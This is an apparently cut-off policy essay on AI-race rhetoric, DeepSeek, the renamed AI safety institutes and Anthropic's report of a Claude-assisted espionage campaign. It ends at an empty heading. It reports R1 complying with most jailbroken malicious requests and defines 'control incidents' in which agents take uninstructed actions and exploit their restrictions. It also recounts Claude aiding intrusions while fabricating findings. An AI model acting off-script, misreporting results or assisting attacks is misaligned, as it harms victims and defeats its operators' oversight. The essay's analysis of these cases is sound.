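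Investors and politicians drew conflicting lessons from R1, and both could cite DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. Investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought computing power might matter less than they had believed, while politicians who wanted a national effort concluded that America must build much more of it.

### What later checks found

One dispute concerned DeepSeek's chips. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, until the United States banned that too in 2023. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, American officials claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In the Nature paper's supplement, DeepSeek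 acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work on a smaller model, which doesn't settle the claim about the H100s.

In late September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The best American model in the comparison beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that one smaller American model matched DeepSeek's performance at about a third less cost. In security tests using a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

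CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to choose American models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The evaluation also came eight months after R1's release in January and included American models newer than R1, so it does not show that R1 was unimpressive when it appeared. But the difference in resistance to jailbreaks is too large for timing to explain, and it would matter to any business that built a product on the model. The difference is a poor measure of what determined attackers could do, because they can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

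*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% over the 13 months to early 2025. The percentages come from a ranking based on users' votes for the answers they prefer, so they cannot be converted into months of progress. Mahmood wrote in May 2026 that open-weight models take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier. He gave no source, but the research group Epoch AI had published the same estimate in October 2025. Epoch put the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months. The three-month and seven-month estimates cover different sets of models, because some open-weight models are not Chinese and some Chinese models are closed.

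The gap is therefore plausibly three to seven months, measured on benchmarks against released models. The true gap may be wider because, as Mahmood also observes, American companies no longer release their best models to the public. Even a seven-month lag leaves little time to prepare defences against a dangerous capability, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects a lead to last.

### Company submissions and the AI Action Plan

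DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Weeks later the White House invited advice on an "AI Action Plan", and companies responded in March 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. It also argued that state laws on AI could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly for national security risks.

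The White House published the plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster infrastructure permits, less state regulation and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls and government evaluations of Chinese models. Companies got much of what they had asked for, although an administration that favoured deregulation would have wanted most of it anyway.

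The meaning of winning had also changed. Under Biden it meant reaching AGI first and keeping the best chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He therefore thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H800, to approved customers in China.

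### Who gains from the race story

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the resulting bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety oversight in the hope of gaining security through speed. Race language makes this look like the only patriotic option by turning policy choices into questions of national survival. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that America would beat China by innovating faster and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

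Abiri does not deny that AI raises security problems, but he argues that forgoing regulation to win the AI race makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and winning without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks each condition fails, because rivals catch up within months, clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and the same capabilities soon reach terrorists and hostile states. His first point is the strongest, and R1 supports it. The second is weaker, since much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and carmakers and chemical companies may respond to rules differently from AI developers.

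Abiri finds a similar bargain in China. In 2023, regulators dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing of generative AI but kept their rules on political content, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology". Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes decisions.

Transformer's article describes who spread the idea of an AI race with China. It says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged more military spending on AI to counter China and won large contracts. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required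 safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.

But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia used it to argue against them. Some advocates also had nothing to sell. Transformer describes the influence of Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which funded think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The article establishes that many people with money at stake repeated the race story, but not that they disbelieved it or that officials would have thought differently without them.

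Transformer's more serious criticism is that the story misdescribes China. The country's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the government has not gathered computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government could change course without announcing it. The public evidence points much more strongly to competition over technology and markets than to a Chinese state push to build AGI quickly.

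### The case for taking the rivalry seriously

The race framing can be defended even if China is not racing to build AGI. China's armed forces will use AI either way, and a government that ignored a rival's progress in a technology useful for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons research would be negligent. R1 showed how quickly a Chinese company could approach the frontier despite chip restrictions. Mahmood rejects "safetyism" as firmly as opponents of regulation do, but he still wants the government to test frontier models independently, tighten controls on chips, and protect AI companies from theft. He warns that no major AI company could stop a capable state from stealing its best model, and that a thief could easily remove the safeguards.

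That demand for more oversight comes from someone who wants American dominance. Concern about China can win support for safety measures from people who would not accept them on safety grounds alone.

Chip controls are the clearest result, and R1 seemed at first to prove them useless. But DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the first set of rules, since it trained on H800s that, according to Nvidia, it had received before the United States banned them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models, which is true, but complete prevention is a demanding standard. The controls were slowing DeepSeek down if its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was being candid when he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

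Talk of a race with China seems to have produced more warnings about stolen model weights than safeguards against theft. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May Trump's officials announced that they would rescind it. A year later Mahmood was still asking for basic protection against theft.

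### Which policies the framing changed

Politicians cite China in support of many different policies, so a speech about the race is poor evidence that the race caused a policy. Better evidence would be that the argument about the race came before the policy, that the people who made it took part in the decision, and that the policy makes little sense without it.

The chip controls of October 2022 meet all three conditions. The NSCAI had called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment the year before, its former commissioner Jason Matheny helped develop the controls, and a ban on selling chips to one country has no purpose apart from rivalry with that country. The belief in a sprint to AGI probably mattered less then, before ChatGPT's release, but it helps explain why Biden's officials kept tightening the rules afterwards. Military spending is a weaker case. The Pentagon's request for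 AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as the commission had urged, but the technology also improved a great deal in those years, which may account for some of the increase.

R1 gave officials a new justification for repealing Biden's executive order, but it did not cause the repeal. Sacks said the model showed that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO". Trump had signed the repeal on the day R1 was released, and his party had promised it in its platform the previous summer. We should be similarly cautious about crediting the race with China for the deregulatory parts of the AI Action Plan, though it may have made them easier to defend. The race also plausibly shaped the plan's emphasis on exporting American technology.

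In some cases the framing failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. In the following year, Congress did not set up the commission's proposed Manhattan Project. Trump compared his Genesis Mission, a November 2025 programme for using AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, but it had no mandate to win a race to AGI.

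The framing may also have affected debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but if it is typical, describing AI development as a race makes an actual race more likely.

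## How government AI safety institutes became security institutes

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models in cooperation with the companies that build them. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the US institute was renamed CAISI in June, before it evaluated DeepSeek's models that September. The two bodies are their governments' main testers of frontier models, so what they study largely determines which risks officials have evidence about.

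### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. Its original aim, quoted by eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would draw on the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

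Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek called the new remit a significant departure from the original mandate. Both can be right, since Hogarth was describing the staff's work, while eWeek was comparing the new remit with what the government had promised in 2023.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he also warned that risks might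 come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, a subject the press release had barely touched.

Some observers suspected American pressure. Days before Kyle spoke, the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes that line and cites a Politico story headed "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute". The timing is suggestive, but the government can hardly have arranged a new team and its partnerships in a few days. It is more likely to have anticipated the US administration's attitude than to have reacted to one speech.

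The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so the government was becoming a partner of a company it also evaluates. This is a conflict of interest that renaming the institute did not remove, although it doesn't show that any test was lenient.

### The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation

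The American renaming followed on 3 June 2025, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but two sentences later he invoked national security himself, promising that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards".

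CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Lutnick gave it six tasks, including voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two tasks concern foreign systems, which CAISI was to compare with American ones and check for backdoors and foreign influence. Another task, unusual for a testing laboratory, was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

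| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Main focus | Main focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Excluded, left to the department | Not mentioned |
| Harm from models that act without human direction | Included in Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |
| Rival countries' models | Tests of models from any country | Two of six tasks |
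| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | To be resisted |

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's "core mission" continuing under a new name. The table supports both readings, because the weapons and cyber work continued while the government added commercial and diplomatic duties.

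### Whether the work changed

Work on cyberattacks changed least. The two institutes had tested a model together before its release while both still had "safety" in their names, according to NIST's list of publications. The British institute still publishes cyber results and the conditions under which it obtained them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes one result from December 2026. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and it disclosed that no human defenders were present and that the model ran without its usual safeguards, which lets readers judge how far the test was from a real break-in.

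The treatment of loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, changed most. Lutnick's list had not mentioned it for American models. In October 2026 the American body, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" is one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's rules or security measures. The agent itself is the source of the trouble, unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where someone attacks a computer system.

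Under the definition, an agent causes a control incident if it transfers money from a company's accounts on its own initiative to finish some other task. If it makes the transfer because it read a web page where a criminal had hidden an order to do so, the incident is not primarily a control incident, since an adversary instructed the agent. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions, and to assess the risks before starting a training run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws on the centre's own tests of frontier models. A body with a security mandate thus returned to a classic worry of AI safety researchers, but only after agents had caused real incidents.

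Nothing comparable happened with bias and social harms. Britain had given responsibility for bias to another part of government, and the American centre's published work since its renaming has focused on security, agents and Chinese models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The shift in subjects is consistent with his complaint, but it is less clear how much the public lost, because a small team of weapons and cyber specialists was not an obvious choice to study discrimination in hiring software.

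### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause would last while agencies carried out the president's executive order of 2 June, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. Officials worried that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly among those who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

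There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers and show a rival government what American testers can and cannot detect. But a testing body can withhold dangerous details and still publish its overall findings, as the British institute does.

The Republican objection sent to the White House also rested on national security. In a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 26 June, Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing models. But he pointed out that CAISI had used its public evaluations of DeepSeek, the latest from May 2026, to warn American businesses away from insecure Chinese models, which it could not have done with a classified report.

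Later events make the Journal's story credible. Garance Burke wrote in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre had no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

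By then the centre had been renamed again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government, and agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit seems to have changed less than its name, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it in Lutnick's words, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

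The centre still publishes some documents, however. It issued the guidance on control incidents in October. On 24 November, it invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These documents explain how to run tests or handle incidents. They do not include results for particular models, which the June instruction reportedly covered.

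### The safety co-option argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that appeals to national security have lowered the standard of proof for AI systems, and that this will leave the country less secure.

Engineers judge nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill against the level of risk that society has decided to tolerate. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers turn such a limit into a target for a specific system in a specific setting. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers then assemble a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence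 that the system meets its target. Starr thought that technical experts should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which are acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without following its methods. The companies write safety cases with no numerical target, and they test general capabilities, whereas an engineer would test one use under stated conditions. An aviation authority, for comparison, certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. The fear of losing to China then serves as a reason to put models into military use before anyone has shown that they are reliable. Because models can leak data and have flaws that adversaries can exploit, deploying them this early creates new weaknesses in the systems they were meant to strengthen. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Israeli forces' use of AI models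 to transcribe and translate intercepted messages for targeting, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic.

This argument is strong for weapons and targeting but applies less directly to the two institutes. The paper mentions the British one only in passing, as taking an approach similar to the Pentagon's. The institutes mostly ask whether a model could help an attacker, and one success is enough to show that it could. Zero Energy, for example, had to be solved only once to be informative. Showing that a system is reliable takes far more evidence. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers would need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, in conditions like those of real use. No cyber range provides that, so the critics would be right to object if a ministry treated an institute's test as approval for military use.

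It is uncertain whether that will happen. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific capabilities that could serve both peaceful and military ends.

The paper's point about who sets the limits applies better to the United States. Budd explains in the letter that the June 2026 order had the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Starr's division of labour depends on the public knowing what the risks are.

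### What a security mandate brought

Defenders of the renamed institutes can cite some practical gains. Experts on biological weapons or state hacking often work in secret, and an institute outside the security services would struggle to use what they know. The British institute gained a criminal misuse team, and the American centre wrote its guidance on control incidents with the NSA. Both institutes already had access to unreleased models under their old names. A security mandate may have helped them keep it, because companies have less reason to refuse a tester they trust with secrets.

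The best argument for renaming the American institute is that the change helped it survive politically. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, a body with "safety" in its name was an obvious next target. MacKenzie attributed the institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. Without the institute, the government would have had no team to publish the DeepSeek evaluations or write the guidance of October 2026.

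The surviving American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. Both bodies have a security mandate, yet the British institute published its Zero Energy results within weeks of the report that the American centre had stopped speaking publicly about individual models. A focus on security therefore does not require silence, although American officials gave security as the reason for theirs.

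## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a 13-page report on the use of its AI programming tool, Claude Code, for spying. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. It believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

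The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, enough to matter in espionage, and said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing its extent, closing accounts and notifying the affected organisations.

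### Where the 80 to 90% came from

The best-known number in the report is Anthropic's estimate that Claude performed 80 to 90% of "tactical operations". Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the activity, the volume of requests and the patterns of use, not from a count of who had done each task, and it published no calculation. In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic instead applied the percentage to "the campaign" as a whole.

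The human share of the work looks much smaller when measured by time than by decisions. In one worked example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People did only about 3 to 5% of the work by time, but they made the decisions that moved each operation forward. They chose the targets, approved the step from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

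Humans may also have done more of the work than Anthropic could tell, because it could see only how they used Claude. Its records would not show time the operators spent building their own software or checking Claude's results elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", presenting credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that anyone could have looked up. The operators therefore had to verify everything Claude claimed to have achieved, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

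The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post's claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The new wording was "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. The post still described this as a speed that human hackers could not match. People typing could not, but ordinary scanning programs also send many requests a second, and the operators were using such programs. The speed is therefore good evidence of automation but weaker evidence that the model was deciding what to do. Anthropic also reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, and took this to mean that the model was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a person.

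### What headlines and legislators kept

Some news reports preserved the qualifications. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) mentioned that people still did 10 to 20% of the work and that the hackers breached only some of their targets, and Fortune (2025) included Anthropic's caveat about fully autonomous attacks. The Wall Street Journal's headline, "Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks", was accurate. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* gave only the upper end of the 80 to 90% range, though the full headline attributed the figure to Anthropic.

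Sceptics also misreported the story. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Anthropic had probably exaggerated, but it overstated Anthropic's claim as "fully AI-orchestrated cyberattacks". Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, described an AI "trained specifically for offensive tasks" and tested in "simulated operations", but the intrusions were real, and Claude Code is a commercial product for programmers.

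The most careful account in Congress was the House Homeland Security Committee's (2025) letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, which mentioned both the human decision points and the fabricated results. The committee's announcement of the letter, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was much less careful. Its headline called the operation "partially autonomous", but its text described "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company", as if Anthropic had been the target. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for "nearly an entire cyber operation", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

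Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement" (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). This is close to Anthropic's own word, "independently", but the senators did not mention that people had authorised each escalation.

The hearing took place on 17 December 2025, and its transcript is the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Josh Brecheen, chair of one of the two subcommittees involved, opened by saying that complex attacks were now possible "with little to no human interaction".

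| Detail from Anthropic's report | House Homeland Security Committee, letter | House Homeland Security Committee, press release | Hassan and Ernst, letter | Brecheen, opening statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Only some intrusions succeeded | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People approved the key steps | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model made errors | Yes | No | No | No |

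Representative Seth Magaziner also presented the campaign as an attack on the United States, telling the hearing that the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country". Anthropic had not named any victims or said that any were American. Its witness, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the targets in his written testimony as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American. Graham also felt the need to tell the members that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself.

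### What security researchers doubted

One of security specialists' three main complaints about Anthropic's report was its lack of technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Companies usually include these when they publish accounts of hacking campaigns. Other organisations can then search their own networks for the same traces, and outside experts can check the account.

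The attribution to China was equally hard to check. Anthropic made it "with high confidence" but gave no reasons in either the report or the post. In *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, heise online asked whether the company had really uncovered and stopped a largely autonomous attack, as it claimed.

The dispute over the model's autonomy was partly factual and partly about what "autonomous" means. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found experts split over how independently the model had worked, and *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* described independent researchers who rejected the claim that the attack was unprecedented. "Autonomous" can mean that an agent works for hours without step-by-step instructions or, in a stronger sense, that it runs an operation from start to finish without anyone's permission.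 Anthropic had evidence of the first and stated openly that it had not seen the second. But it used "autonomous" or "autonomously" dozens of times in 13 pages, so it is partly responsible for readers who understood the word in the stronger sense.

Graham explained the attribution more fully in December than the report had, giving three grounds for it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee transcript. There was technical evidence from the hidden network the operators used to reach Claude, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept to Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could copy them, but holidays are more specific. Neither would distinguish a state's hackers from a private Chinese gang, so the claim of state sponsorship rests mainly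 on the choice of targets and on the network evidence, which Anthropic has not published.

Graham said that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies. This could protect those partners, but independent researchers still did not have the indicators. He conceded most of the critics' points about autonomy. He said the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points", the model's errors had slowed the operators, and the campaign had used no technique that security practitioners did not already know. But his preliminary estimate was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one person.

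That estimate is the strongest reason to take the report seriously. An attacker who can use familiar techniques with a tenth of the staff can attack more organisations, and the techniques don't have to be new to harm the victims. Paganini's term "accelerators" fairly describes what Anthropic saw, but acceleration on that scale would be a serious change if the estimate is right.

### Evidence of similar operations

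Anthropic could call GTG-1002 the first *documented* case only because it could monitor its own customers. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company, so earlier cases may have gone unreported.

At the same hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the House Homeland Security Committee that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing. Over the past year, he said, Google's analysts had found malicious software that calls language models while it runs, to write new code or disguise its own. He wrote in his prepared statement that hackers were "experimenting with" such software in active operations but said at the hearing that they were "deploying" it, and both times he called the development "still nascent". Google's finding supports the view that hackers are handing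 more of their work to models, but it does not confirm Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because malware that calls a model is not the same as an agent that conducts most of a campaign.

Statements from Congress do not confirm it either, because both letters took their description of the attack almost entirely from Anthropic's report. Hassan and Ernst asked Cairncross whether his office knew of any other case in which an autonomous agent had been used this way. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists a further Anthropic report on misuse, published in September 2026, under 37 labels of the same kind as GTG-1002. The labels suggest that Anthropic was tracking many more threats by then, but they do not show how much of the work the models did in each.

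### What Congress and Anthropic asked for

Congress mostly asked for information. The House committee wanted Amodei to explain the campaign in person, but Graham appeared in his place. It also summoned Google, to discuss how cloud providers were adapting, and Quantum Xchange, which sells protection against code-breaking by quantum computers. Hassan and Ernst sent Cairncross six questions, due on 9 January 2026. They asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the group had attacked federal agencies or contractors. They also asked how Cairncross's office would work with AI companies and what help it needed from Congress.

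At the hearing, members cited the incident in support of policies they already favoured. Shri Thanedar wanted a ten-year extension of a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Brecheen wanted faster sharing between agencies and companies. Magaziner used the attack to condemn Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Andy Ogles, who presided, said "if we don't get this right, we're screwed" and that the matter was one of national security, whatever people's politics. Axios reported afterwards that he might set up a working group with industry.

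On Anthropic's behalf, Graham asked for a permanent legal basis for CAISI's testing of models, better channels for sharing threat information, and continued limits on chip exports. He argued that Chinese operators had used an American model because export controls had kept China from building one as good, and that this had allowed Anthropic to catch them. If they had their own, he said, "we simply won't see the attacks coming."

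The attack by itself provides little evidence about chip sales, since the operators needed only accounts with Anthropic. Graham's argument also depends on Chinese models staying well behind, and by Epoch AI's estimate they trailed by only about seven months on average. An attacker might accept a slightly worse model in exchange for privacy. Still, Graham was right that a company can watch for misuse only on its own servers.

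### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics thought the report was meant to produce this kind of political response. Senator Chris Murphy warned about the dangers of unregulated AI within a day of its publication, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, the Meta researcher who had mocked OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into stricter rules that would disadvantage open models. The Decoder covered the exchange in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve themselves, often at their competitors' expense. LeCun also had a stake, because Meta had built its AI strategy around open-weight models.

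Anthropic stood to benefit from its report. It sells closed models, and Graham's point about catching spies on the company's own servers is also an argument against models that anyone can run unobserved. Anthropic ended the report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which it also sells. TechRadar mentioned researchers who suspected the report was just marketing.

But a company that only wanted publicity could have picked a less embarrassing story than foreign spies using its product against governments and going unnoticed for up to two weeks. Anthropic did not ask for a new law in the report. Graham's requests a month later would not have banned open-weight models, and the transparency rules he supported were for the largest developers, including Anthropic. LeCun's charge fits Anthropic's interests better than its requests. The charge also has no bearing on whether the intrusions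 happened. Publishing the technical indicators would have done more to settle that question than arguing about Anthropic's motives.

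## The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview

Four months after Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude Code, a mistake by its staff revealed a new model, Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published on 26 March 2026, described a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so that they could repair their software before that wave arrived.

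Anthropic blamed "human error" in the settings of its publishing software and told Fortune that the files did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data. It confirmed the model's existence and called it a "step change", but did not mention outpacing defenders in its statement. The leaked draft does not show whether Anthropic believed its own warnings, because the company had written it for the public.

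### The announcement and the bank meeting

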